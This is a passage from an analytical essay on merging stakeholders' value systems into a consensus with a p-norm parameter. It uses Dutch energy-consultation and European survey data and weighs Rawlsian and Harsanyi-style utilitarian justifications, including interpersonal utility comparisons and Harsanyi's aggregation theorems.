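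*Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) turned these answers into value systems. Four annotators read the explanations and identified 18 values. The study kept the five with at least 250 mentions: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. The result for each participant was a ranking of the five values and a table of thirty cells, one for each value-option pair. A cell contains 1 if the value was relevant to that person for that option and 0 otherwise.

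The estimates are rough. The procedure starts from one table shared by all participants and corrects it where a person's explanations conflict with it. In the shared table, cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six options, so a ranking based on the points alone puts it first for every participant, however they voted. A ranking based on the explanations alone puts leadership first on average. Siebert and colleagues tested the methods against two human evaluators, who compared pairs of values for individual participants. The evaluators agreed in only 122 of the 269 cases they both judged. Combining points and explanations matched their shared verdicts more than three times as well as points alone, so it is the better estimate. Even so, cost-effectiveness probably ranks first in the results below partly because of the starting table.

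Lera-Leri and colleagues aggregated 795 of these value systems with equal weights. They allowed fractional positions in the consensus ranking and treated two values as tied when their positions were within 0.05 of each other.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
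| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 5 | 2.51 | 2.78 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.97 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tie for first, and the other three values tie for third. At every tested value of p from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness is first, nature is second, and the other three still tie. At p = infinity, all five values tie.

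That final tie reflects very little of what the participants think. Positions run from 1 to 5, and a value is placed at 3 if at least one person ranks it first and another ranks it last, which nearly always happens among 795 people.

The results for the tables of values and options are even odder. At p = 1 the consensus table contains only zeros, so no value is relevant to any option. A cell is 1 only if more than half of the participants have a 1 there, and none of the thirty cells meets that condition. The closest is leadership as a reason for the municipality to take charge, at 45.2%. Self-determination as a reason for residents to generate their own energy reaches 39.6%. At p = infinity every cell is 0.5, because in each cell at least one person has a 1 and at least one has a 0.

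Neither extreme would help the municipality choose, because with all zeros or all halves the six options look alike and no ranking of the values can separate them. The mean at p = 2 does contain usable information, since each cell is the share of participants for whom the value was relevant. Adding up the cells for each option, again as an illustration, gives 0.79 for the municipality taking the lead, 0.78 for residents doing it themselves, 0.52 for large-scale generation, 0.26 for the market, 0.22 for storage and 0.20 for becoming a major supplier. Ranking the options by the points participants gave them produces the same order, except that the market and storage change places.

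The European results at p = infinity look more informative only because they start from country averages. Georgia's 0.94 merges religious and non-religious Georgians into one number, and no country's average reaches the end of a scale. If each respondent had been a stakeholder, some would almost certainly have been at each end of every scale, and the consensus would have been 0.5 for the preference and 0 for every judgement. The criterion therefore protects the most distant country, but that country's average already hides its own dissenters. Whoever decides what counts as a stakeholder can change the result at p = infinity without changing p.

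### How much the furthest gained and the rest lost

Lera-Leri and colleagues measured the trade-off by the gaps between the individual value systems and the consensus. In the Dutch rankings, the largest gap fell by 33%, from 3.0 positions at p = 1 to 2.0 at p = infinity, while the mean gap rose by up to 8%. The worst-off criterion thus reduced the largest gap with only a small rise in the mean, but in this case it produced a consensus that no longer ranked anything.

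For the tables of values and options, the largest gap halved from 1.0 to 0.5, and Lera-Leri and colleagues report that the mean gap grew sevenfold. (Their averages suggest a somewhat smaller rise. With a consensus of zeros, the mean gap equals the average cell, about 0.09, and 0.5 is about 5.4 times that.) Most participants have a 1 in only a few of the thirty cells, so a table of zeros matches them exactly in nearly every cell. The table of halves makes all the gaps equal by being wrong by 0.5 for everyone in every cell.

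Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure and a slightly larger set of 876 participants. On their utility score, where 0 is a perfect match, every participant scored between −12.33 and −8 under the egalitarian table. The utilitarian table produced the widest spread of all the methods they compared, with some very low scores. When participants could instead form groups, a moderate tolerance produced eight groups. Becoming a major energy supplier ranked first in one group and last in another, a kind of disagreement that a single consensus cannot show at any p.

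In the European data, Lera-Leri and colleagues report that the maximum gap falls and the mean gap rises slightly, but they give no percentages. For the preference with equal weights, these can be calculated from the country list. Georgia's gap shrinks from 0.44 at p = 1 to 0.36 at p = infinity, about 17%, while the mean gap over all countries rises from 0.181 to 0.186, about 3%. The mean rises so little because the countries were already spread out on both sides and no compromise could be close to most of them. In the Dutch tables, a large majority agreed on nearly every cell, so moving away from the majority raised the mean gap much more.

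### Why the same p can lean either way

Neither extreme worked well on the Dutch data, so an intermediate p is attractive. To help interpret such values, Lera-Leri and colleagues define a transition point, the p whose consensus is equally far from those at p = 1 and p = infinity. They call values below it utilitarian and values above it egalitarian. They also define a limit point, beyond which raising p barely changes the minimised distance.

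| Data | Transition point | Limit point |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch rankings | about 3 | 13 |
| Dutch tables of values and options | about 3 | 15 |
| European preferences, population weights | between 2 and 3 | 6 |
| European judgements, population weights | between 2 and 3 | 7 |

The published values show that the consensus at p = 3 can be closer to either the utilitarian end (p = 1) or the egalitarian end (p = infinity), depending on the dataset. In the European data, the consensus preference for religiosity is 0.444 at p = 1, 0.521 at p = 3 and 0.580 at p = infinity, so the p = 3 value is closer to the egalitarian end. In the Dutch rankings, the consensus at p = 3 is 0.67 away from the utilitarian ranking and 0.72 away from the egalitarian one, so it leans slightly utilitarian.

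This is because the outcome also depends on how many people have large gaps and how many have small ones. Suppose a few outliers are 1.5 times as far from the consensus as a crowd on the other side. Each outlier then pulls 1.5^(p−1) times as hard as each member of the crowd. If the crowd is five times as numerous, the two groups pull equally hard at about p = 5. If it is twenty times as numerous, this takes a p of more than 8. The consensus therefore moves toward the extremes at a lower p for a handful of scattered countries than for hundreds of residents with similar opinions, which fits the higher limit points in the Dutch data.

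In the European data with population weights, the consensus at p = 2.5 leaned egalitarian for the judgements and slightly utilitarian for the preferences. Lera-Leri and colleagues give this as one reason to let a designer set p separately for the two parts of a value system. However, the transition point for the judgements depends on which of the tied solutions at p = infinity a program returns, so it can shift even if the opinions stay the same.

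In the Dutch rankings, any p above the limit point of 13 counts as fully egalitarian. The distance has levelled off by then, but cost-effectiveness and nature approach 3 slowly, and at p = 10 they are at 2.74 and 2.89. A consensus just past the limit point would therefore probably still rank cost-effectiveness first, whereas the consensus at p = infinity is a complete tie.

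## Whether distance from the consensus shows how badly a stakeholder fares

The labels "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" fit the two extremes of p only if a stakeholder who is further from the consensus is also worse off. Salas-Molina and colleagues build in this assumption by defining society's welfare as the negative of the distance, so welfare peaks at zero when everyone agrees with the consensus and falls as the gaps grow.

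The gap between a stakeholder and the consensus, however, is a difference between opinions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a survey respondent may be reporting what would make their own life go better, what they think best once other people and moral considerations count, or how something rates by one particular standard, such as harmfulness. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, but adding up their answers would not show whether such a model is good once the copyright holders count too. The judgements in a value system are ratings by a particular standard, and the preferences between values are closer to overall moral opinions, so neither records how well a stakeholder's life goes.

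### Who counts as worst-off

Rawls identified the least advantaged by their share of "primary goods", the things people need whatever they want to do with their lives. These include income and wealth, basic rights and liberties, opportunities, the powers that come with offices, and the social conditions that support self-respect. An outsider can assess most of these without knowing what anyone believes. Two citizens with the same rights, income and opportunities are about equally well off by this measure, even if one loves the government's values and the other detests them.

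Lera-Leri and colleagues cite Rawls for the worst-off criterion, but their formula treats whoever disagrees most with the consensus as the worst-off. It can therefore count a millionaire with eccentric opinions as worst-off and a destitute person who shares the majority's outlook as among the best-off.

Sometimes the stakeholders farthest from the consensus are also those who fare worst. In the ramps example from Abia Alonso and colleagues, residents with restricted mobility lack something their neighbours take for granted. If this also leads them to give the most extreme grades, the worst-off criterion helps the people Rawls would want to help.

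Distance from the consensus shows how badly a stakeholder fares only if people's opinions follow their needs. A resident who has hardly left her flat for years may have stopped expecting anything from the city and grade accessibility no higher than her neighbours do. She would then be close to the consensus and count as well served. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the related worry that oppressive social norms can shape people's preferences against their own interests.

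In the European survey, distance from the consensus does not show how badly the people affected fare. Respondents judged homosexual couples as parents, but neither those couples nor their children are stakeholders. A gay couple in Azerbaijan enters the calculation only as a tiny part of the national average, which is the most negative in the data and which the formula protects at p = infinity. With population weights, raising p made the norm permitting adoption misaligned, so the setting named after Rawls does nothing for the people whose family life is at stake. Rawls might have treated this as a matter of equal liberty, which he ranked above his principle about the least advantaged.

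A different choice of stakeholders could bring the two measures closer together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers who collect judgements of harm might select the people the harm would affect most directly, partly for moral reasons and partly because these people tend to know more about the harm. A designer has to make this choice before running the formula, and no value of p can make up for leaving the affected people out.

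### How fast loss grows with distance

Even if more distance always means more loss, the loss need not grow in proportion. Suppose that a stakeholder at distance d from the consensus suffers a loss of d^a, and that society counts a loss L as L^b when it adds up everyone's losses. The exponent a describes people. Doubling the distance doubles the loss if a = 1 and quadruples it if a = 2. The exponent b is a moral weight. With b = 1, society simply adds up the losses, as a utilitarian would, and with a higher b it gives extra weight to the larger ones. The total to minimise is

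Σ (d_i^a)^b = Σ d_i^(ab)

so the p in the formula is a times b. The same p can therefore express different moral positions:

| p | a (how loss grows) | b (moral weight) | Moral position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Utilitarian |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | Large losses count for less than their size |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Utilitarian |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Large losses count for more than their size |

If a stakeholder's loss grows with the square of their distance from the consensus, minimising the sum of squared distances is utilitarian, and a utilitarian should choose the mean. The setting called utilitarian minimises the sum of unsquared distances, so in this case it discounts large losses, which neither utilitarians nor egalitarians recommend. If loss instead grows in proportion to distance, minimising squared distances gives priority to stakeholders far from the consensus.

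The utilitarian consensus for the five stakeholders in the earlier example, Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eva, depends on a. If loss equals distance, the median of 0.30 gives the smallest total loss. If loss equals squared distance, the mean of 0.42 gives the smallest total, 0.31, compared with 0.38 at the median. A utilitarian who changed only their view of how loss grows with distance would therefore move the consensus from 0.30 to 0.42.

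A researcher cannot tell from the grades which value of a is right, because Eva's grade is 0.9 either way. The researcher would have to ask her, for example, whether she would prefer a consensus exactly 0.2 away from her or an even chance of perfect agreement and a gap of 0.4. If she wants to keep her average loss low and her loss is proportional to distance, she should be indifferent. If her loss grows with the square of distance, she should prefer the certain gap, because her loss would be 0.04 instead of an average of 0.08. Neither the European nor the Dutch data include answers to such questions, so anyone who sets p is guessing a fact about people and choosing a moral weight with a single number.

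Economists face the same ambiguity with incomes. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) observe in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* that if each extra pound does less for a person than the one before, a utilitarian will give equal incomes to two people who differ only in name. The utilitarian does this because extra money has a diminishing effect, and does not care how utility itself is distributed. Salas-Molina and colleagues compare p with the parameter in Anthony Atkinson's 1970 measure of income inequality, which expresses how averse its user is to inequality. They describe p as a degree of aversion to utilitarianism, but a designer who sets p = 2 may be a utilitarian who thinks that large disagreements do disproportionate harm.

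The worst-off criterion largely avoids this problem. If loss grows with distance along the same curve for everyone, the person farthest from the consensus also has the largest loss, whatever the curve's shape. The criterion therefore still selects the midpoint of the extremes.

Loss may not follow a smooth curve, though. If a system acts only on which value ranks first, a small change in the consensus matters only when it changes the ranking. The worst-off criterion sets the consensus at 0.55, which is 0.35 away from both Ana and Eva. But the system then puts A first, so Eva gets the ranking she wants, while Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan all get the opposite of what they prefer.

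Abia Alonso and colleagues recognise that a consensus on values may not lead to decisions people agree with. They propose a principle called minimal decision divergence, which measures the distance between two value systems by how different the resulting decisions would be. In a participatory budget, where residents help choose which projects a city funds, each citizen's value system would produce a list of projects, and the method would look for a consensus whose list is as close as possible to theirs. They leave building such a method to future work. The method would get closer to what happens to people, but it would still need a measure of how much each difference matters, since two lists might differ only by a bench or only by the one ramp into the town hall.

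### Comparing one person's loss with another's

Both criteria also require interpersonal comparisons, which are claims that one person's loss or level of welfare is larger than another's. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if we know only how each person ranks the options, any method of combining the rankings that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions makes one person a dictator. In 1970 Amartya Sen set out a framework for studying what becomes possible with richer information about people's utilities, and *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) reviews the results. Adding up utilities requires comparing people's gains and losses ("Ana loses more from this change than Eva gains"). Maximin, which picks the option whose worst-off person fares best, requires comparing their levels of welfare ("Ana is worse off than Eva").

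An invented choice between two options that affect two people shows why the requirements differ. Higher numbers are better.

| Utilities | Option X | Option Y | Chosen by the sum | Chosen by maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first recorded | 2 and 9 | 4 and 6 | X | Y |
| With 10 added to the first person's numbers | 12 and 9 | 14 and 6 | X | X |
| With the square root taken of every number | 1.41 and 3 | 2 and 2.45 | Y | Y |

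Adding 10 to the first person's numbers does not change how much anyone gains or loses by switching options, so X still has the higher sum. But it makes the first person the better-off of the two, so maximin now selects X instead of Y. Taking square roots keeps all the levels in the same order, so maximin still selects Y. But it shrinks differences between large numbers more than differences between small ones, so Y now has the higher sum.

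d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that this difference in information can account for the whole disagreement between the two approaches. They start from three conditions. The ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities in those two options, an option ranks higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and swapping people's names changes nothing. If only gains and losses are comparable, the utilitarian sum is the one rule that meets these conditions. If only levels are comparable, and two mild conditions also hold, the one rule left is leximin, which works like maximin but breaks ties by looking at the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. One of the mild conditions is that people who are indifferent between all the options should not affect the choice, and the other rules out always siding with the best-off. The utilitarian sum satisfies both as well. Two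 planners could therefore agree on all these conditions and still adopt opposite rules because they disagree about what anyone can know about other people's welfare.

A shared scale from 0 to 1 assumes both kinds of comparison. It assumes that moving the consensus 0.1 towards Eva helps her exactly as much as moving it 0.1 away from Ana hurts Ana, and that the two women are equally badly off when each is 0.35 from the consensus.

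An intermediate p also requires an assumption about where each person's loss is zero, and the formula puts that point at perfect agreement for everyone. Suppose one consensus gives two people losses of 5 and 5, and another gives them losses of 1 and 7. At p = 2 these are tied, because the squares add up to 50 in both cases. If everyone's loss is really 2 larger, the totals become 98 and 90, and the second consensus is better. The change doesn't affect which consensus has the smaller sum of losses or which has the smaller maximum loss. Roberts calls comparisons that include a zero point "ratio-scale" comparability and treats them as more demanding than comparisons of gains and levels together.

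Abia Alonso and colleagues warn that preferences are not directly comparable when people interpret the values differently. One person may associate security with gun control and another with owning a gun. If both grade security over freedom at 0.8, the distance between them on that entry is zero, but they want opposite policies. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest splitting such a value in two, for example into "public security" and "personal security".

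People may also care to different degrees. Suppose the question matters twice as much to Eva as to the others, so that a given distance costs her twice as much. The worst-off criterion should then balance Ana's gap against double Eva's:

x − 0.2 = 2(0.9 − x)

This puts the consensus at 0.67 instead of 0.55. Doubling Eva's weight has this effect only in the formula of Salas-Molina and colleagues, where weights still affect the result at p = infinity. At p = 1, Eva now counts as two people. Three of the six are then at 0.3 or below and three are at 0.4 or above, so any consensus from 0.30 to 0.40 is equally good.

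At p = 2, the consensus depends on whether distance or loss is squared. If loss grows with the square of distance and society adds up the losses, Eva's weight doubles and the consensus is 0.50. If loss grows in proportion to distance and society squares the losses before adding them, her doubled loss counts four times as much and the consensus is 0.60. The two interpretations of p give the same result only if everyone cares equally.

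Eva's grade of 0.9 shows how strongly she prefers A to B, but not how much living with B would hurt her. She could be devastated or hardly notice, so we can't tell from the grade whether she cares twice as much.

Sen's partial comparability allows rough comparisons between people. In his example, we can accept that Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we cannot put numbers on the gain or the losses. For the five stakeholders, we might assume only that nobody cares more than twice as much as anybody else. Under the sum-of-distances criterion (p = 1), the consensus stays between 0.30 and 0.40, so B always ranks first. Eva alone would have to care more than four times as much as each of the others to guarantee that A ranked first. Under the worst-off criterion, the consensus can be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.67, so either value could rank first.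 The sum-of-distances criterion is more robust here because four of the five people are on the same side. With a split of three to two, doubling the weight of the two would be enough to change its ranking.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some comparisons are easy. If one person's refusal to wear a mask would make another severely ill, the illness matters more than the inconvenience. But we can judge this case, like Nero's, because we know what happens to the people involved, and that information is missing from a table of grades.

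### Hostile and unreasonable views

Some distances may deserve no weight even if they measure real losses, but both criteria use only the ratings, not people's reasons for them. Suppose that 100 residents judge whether barring an ethnic minority from the public swimming pool promotes community. Ninety-nine rate it at −0.9 and one bigot rates it at 1.0. The sum-of-distances criterion gives the median, −0.9, but the worst-off criterion gives the midpoint of the extremes, 0.05, a mild endorsement of the ban. Now suppose that 60 residents rate the ban at 0.9 and the 40 who belong to the minority rate it at −1.0. The sum-of-distances criterion then gives 0.9, an endorsement of the ban, and the worst-off criterion gives −0.05.

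John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, wanted to exclude antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that our moral obligations to others come from general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt someone else. The bigot's preference would then not count, although his interest in using the pool would.

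The economist Ng, discussing Harsanyi, goes further and argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for others' welfare, whether malicious or altruistic, when it makes their preferences diverge from their own welfare. This rule avoids sorting good motives from bad ones, but it would be drastic for value systems, because many of their entries are opinions about how other people should live or be treated. Applied strictly, it could remove the altruist's support for ramps along with the bigot's support for the ban.

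In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls looked for principles that people with different but reasonable doctrines could all accept. Reasonable citizens, in his sense, offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do. They also accept that thoughtful people can disagree about religion and morality, so they do not use political power to impose their whole outlook on everyone. A religious doctrine that condemns divorce can be reasonable if its followers do not insist on banning it. Lera-Leri and colleagues appeal to Rawls's idea that people hold different reasonable but contrasting beliefs, but their formula includes every value system, whether or not it is reasonable in this sense.

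One objection to both filters is that someone has to decide what to exclude, and that person may gain more power over the result than the person who sets p. In the European data at p = infinity, the judgement of adoption taken from non-religious respondents is about −0.08. An official who excluded Azerbaijan and Armenia as unreasonable would raise it to 0.05. The answers from those two countries may reflect malice, religious conviction or mistaken beliefs about children's welfare, and the survey does not show which.

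Harsanyi's other filter, which would set aside choices that people make rashly or in strong excitement, met a similar objection. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, argues that this filter makes Harsanyi's theory internally inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual liberty.

Leaving every view in is also a choice, however, and the pool example shows that it can do harm. Filtering out hostile views would not be enough by itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe annotators, the people who label examples for training AI systems, most of whom fail to notice certain forms of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes. The majority's labels can then produce a harmful system even if no annotator wishes anyone harm.

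A designer could instead take some questions out of the aggregation. The city could guarantee everyone access to the pool and use the formula only to set its opening hours. This would avoid the need to inspect residents' motives, but someone would still have to decide what to guarantee.

### Disagreement as a burden in itself

The best defence of distance as a measure of how badly someone fares is that living under values far from your own can be a burden even if your income and health don't suffer. A pacifist whose taxes pay for weapons may be no poorer than her neighbours, but she has to support something she believes is deeply wrong. On this view, the distance is part of the harm she suffers rather than a proxy for some other harm. Rawls's list of primary goods leaves some room for this idea. It includes the social conditions of self-respect, and public rules that treat a person's convictions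 as worthless could damage those conditions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system's standards should be justified to each stakeholder on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject. This gives some support to using distance as a measure of how badly a stakeholder fares, because a consensus may be harder to justify to someone whose views are far from it. But whether she can accept a rule also depends on the reasons behind it. The pacifist might accept a defence budget that a fair vote approved and reject a smaller one that a general imposed, even though the smaller one is closer to her view.

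The defence also applies only to people who have convictions and must live with the result. Residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, the Dutch municipality that consulted its public about energy, meet both conditions, and a resident who values the landscape above everything could reasonably feel burdened by a policy that puts cost first. It is less clear how she is burdened if the consensus table gives 0.5 for whether a value is relevant to an energy option and she would have put 0. The defence fits the European case even less well. Individual Azerbaijanis may feel alienated from a European consensus, but Azerbaijan as a country does not, and the formula measures distance from the national average, which some Azerbaijanis find just as alien.

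## Harsanyi's argument for the sum and the objections to it

Even if distance from the consensus shows how badly a stakeholder fares, a designer who sets p = 1 still needs a reason to add the distances up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took the adding up for granted. Harsanyi tried to supply the missing argument by asking how people and societies should choose under risk.

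### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, sketched a test of impartiality. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, illustrate it with a poor person who recommends an income distribution that favours the poor. An outsider can't tell whether he is judging fairly or serving himself. If he had to choose before learning whether he would be rich or poor, he couldn't favour his own position.

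In the form Harsanyi gave it in 1977, the argument has three premises:

1. One option is morally better than another exactly when someone with an equal chance of ending up in each person's place would prefer it.
2. This impartial observer follows expected-utility theory.
3. When she imagines being Ana, with Ana's tastes, she ranks the options as Ana does.

Expected-utility theory gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks a gamble by the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The utilities come from a person's own preferences. Her best outcome gets 1 and her worst gets 0. If she finds a third outcome exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.7.

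With n people, the observer has a probability of 1/n of being each of them, so her expected utility is the average:

W = (U_1 + U_2 + … + U_n) / n

Suppose one policy gives three people utilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another gives each of them 0.6. The first averages 0.7, so the observer picks it, although she has a one-in-three chance of getting 0.3. For a fixed population, the policy with the highest average also has the highest sum. Rawls imagined a similar choice but argued for protecting the worst-off, and Harsanyi attacked that conclusion in 1975.

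One objection to the first premise is that not knowing who you will be is different from having an equal chance of being anyone. If observers may use their own probabilities, they can weight the same people differently, and the argument no longer leads to a single answer. A defender can reply that the equal chances express a moral decision to count everyone equally. Mongin and Pivato think this defeats the purpose, because the argument was supposed to derive fairness from ignorance. But a designer who already accepts equal weights loses little by treating them as a moral assumption.

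The third premise requires the observer to know what it is like to have someone else's tastes. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), Harsanyi accepts that we often get this wrong but denies that our mistakes make the comparisons meaningless. He is confident about comparisons of ordinary pleasures and calamities. He is much less sure how anyone could judge whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim, but he thinks few political decisions depend on such cases. Merging value systems, however, constantly depends on judgments of this difficult kind. For example, it is harder to judge how much it bothers Eva that the consensus ranks B above A than how much a toothache would bother her.

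### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reached a similar result without asking anyone to imagine being someone else. This second argument also has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected-utility theory.
2. Society's ranking satisfies them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

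The axioms require a complete and consistent ranking in which no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. They also require that mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries never changes which is better, a condition called independence. If all three premises hold, society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to any comparison:

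W = a_1U_1 + a_2U_2 + … + a_nU_n + b

A simplified version of Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example shows where the sum comes from. Ann and Bob both like bananas best (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6, and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.8. Society's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. The task is to find society's utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

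| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann gets an apple, Bob gets a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Lottery 2 | Ann gets an apple, Bob gets a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob gets a strawberry |

In both lotteries, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Ann and Bob are therefore indifferent between the lotteries, and by the third premise society is too. Society's utility for each lottery is the average of its utilities for the heads and tails outcomes, and its utility is 0 when both people get coconuts. So society's utility when Ann gets the apple and Bob gets the strawberry equals its utility when Ann gets the apple and Bob gets a coconut, plus its utility when Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets the strawberry.

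The third premise also helps fix those two amounts. Ann finds an apple as good as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut either way, society must value Ann's apple at 0.6 times the value of her banana. Suppose society assigns 0.5 to a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and 0.5 to the reverse. The apple and the strawberry together are then worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7.

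The two 0.5s are the weights, and the premises don't determine them. Society could value Ann's banana at 0.9 and Bob's at 0.1, which would change the total to 0.62. Mongin and Pivato note that, with only the indifference premise, weights can be negative. They are positive if society also prefers whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody. To make them equal, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being.

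The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether Germany should get more weight than Iceland in the European data, where that choice mattered at least as much as the choice of p. If impartiality applies to people, and a country's figures represent its citizens, the weights should follow population.

### Fair lotteries

Peter Diamond (1967) objected to the premise that society must obey the axioms. Suppose an indivisible good can go to either of two people, and whoever gets it has a utility of 1 while the other has 0. Society can either give it to the first person or toss a coin to decide who gets it. The sum of expected utilities is 1 either way, so society should be indifferent, but Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance.

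Harsanyi replied that societies should meet the same standards of rationality as individuals. Sen pointed out that this assumes an answer to the disputed question of what those standards are. Harsanyi also argued that a "great lottery of life" had already decided which person each of the two would be, so a further lottery would add no fairness. But that lottery, if it took place at all, is over, and the second person, who lost it, can still ask for a chance at the good.

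A defender of the axioms has a better reply if being passed over without a chance is itself bad for the second person. His utility under the first policy is then below 0, and the sum already favours the coin. This reply doesn't work if the unfairness matters without making him worse off.

Weakening the axioms doesn't remove the problem either. Under both policies, one person ends up with 1 and the other with 0, however the coin lands. Mongin and Pivato observe that if society doesn't care which person gets the good, and treats policies as equally good when their results are equally good whether the coin lands heads or tails, it must be indifferent between the two policies. Anyone who sides with Diamond has to value the chance itself as well as the results.

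Chances could matter in merging value systems when several solutions tie. In the European survey with equal weights, solutions tied over whether religiosity or permissiveness ranks first. Whether a coin toss or a quirk of the software breaks the tie makes no difference under the sum-of-distances criterion, but Diamond's objection is a reason to prefer the coin toss.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

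Both theorems assume that everyone uses the same probabilities. This is reasonable for coin tosses but not for public policy, where people often disagree about what will happen. In an example with figures from Mongin and Pivato, two shopkeepers are considering a new road. The first thinks there is a 60% chance that it will bring traffic past his shop, and the second thinks the chance is 40%. If it does, the first gains 20 units of utility and the second loses 10. If it doesn't, the first loses 10 and the second gains 20. Each expects to gain 8, so both want the road, but each thinks the more likely outcome is the one that would hurt the other.

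Philippe Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity", and it undermines the premise that society should follow unanimous preferences. In 1995 he proved that if two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, a society made up of them generally can't respect their unanimous preferences and also maximise an expected utility of its own. Value systems often differ in both ways, because some of their judgements, such as whether a lower speed limit promotes safety, are partly predictions.

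Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that society should follow unanimous preferences only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. Society then adds up people's utilities but takes a weighted average of their probabilities. Averaging corresponds to p = 2, so a designer might have a reason to use it for factual judgements, whatever p is right for preferences.

However, averages can lose information. Suppose that an accident had one of three causes, and two investigators both give the causes probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. One then rules out the third cause and the other rules out the first. Each now gives the second cause a probability of about 4%, although their findings together prove that it was the cause. Merging two reports of 4% gives 4% at every p, so the investigators would have to share their evidence to reach the right answer.

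### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Even if all of Harsanyi's premises hold, his theorems may not support utilitarianism. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that expected-utility numbers represent how people rank lotteries and need not measure how well their lives go. If someone prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a certain $500, her utility must rise more with the second $500 than with the first. But this only restates her preference for the gamble, so the second $500 might not do her more good than the first.

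The difference between utility and well-being can change the moral conclusion. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to 4.47. If one has 10 and the other has none, the total is 3.16. A society that maximises the sum of utilities prefers the equal division, whereas a utilitarian should be indifferent because total well-being is 10 in both cases. Maximising the sum of utilities here amounts to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

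Harsanyi answered that if Sen would choose policies by adding up these utilities, refusing to call them welfare only hides that he is a utilitarian. Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, agrees that this reply misses Sen's point but defends Harsanyi on other grounds. She argues that words such as "well-being" had no settled scale before decision theory, just as calling one box "twice the size" of another could mean that it has twice the height or twice the volume. If no fact settles what it means for one improvement to be twice as large as another, Harsanyi was free to define it by choices under risk.

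Greaves's defence may justify Harsanyi's use of the word "utilitarian", but anyone who accepts another way of measuring well-being will still see a substantive disagreement. Health economists, for example, sometimes measure well-being without lotteries by asking how many years in poor health would be as good as one year in good health. The answers could differ from those that lotteries give.

Part of the argument for adding up survives the objection. Mongin and Pivato point out that even if the utilities don't measure welfare, society's ranking can still take the form of a sum, once a separate function has transformed each person's number. In such a sum, a trade-off between Ana and Ben that doesn't affect Eva never depends on how well off she is. Harsanyi also endorsed a third theorem, which Marcus Fleming first proved in 1952. It derives a sum from this independence and some technical conditions,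 without using probabilities.

Every finite p satisfies the independence condition, because U_p ranks options by a sum of transformed distances, but the worst-off criterion violates it. Suppose one option leaves Ana and Ben each 0.2 from the consensus, while another leaves them 0.3 and 0.05 away. If Eva is 0.6 away in both cases, the largest distance is the same and the options tie. If Eva is at the consensus in both cases, the first option wins. Fleming's theorem therefore counts against p = infinity, but it gives no reason to prefer p = 1 to p = 2 or p = 10.

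### The separateness of persons

Rawls's objection to the sum applies even if the utilities measure welfare. A person may sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Rawls accused utilitarians of extending this reasoning to a whole society, as if it were a single person. But when a policy makes Eva worse off and helps Ana, Ana's gain does not compensate Eva.

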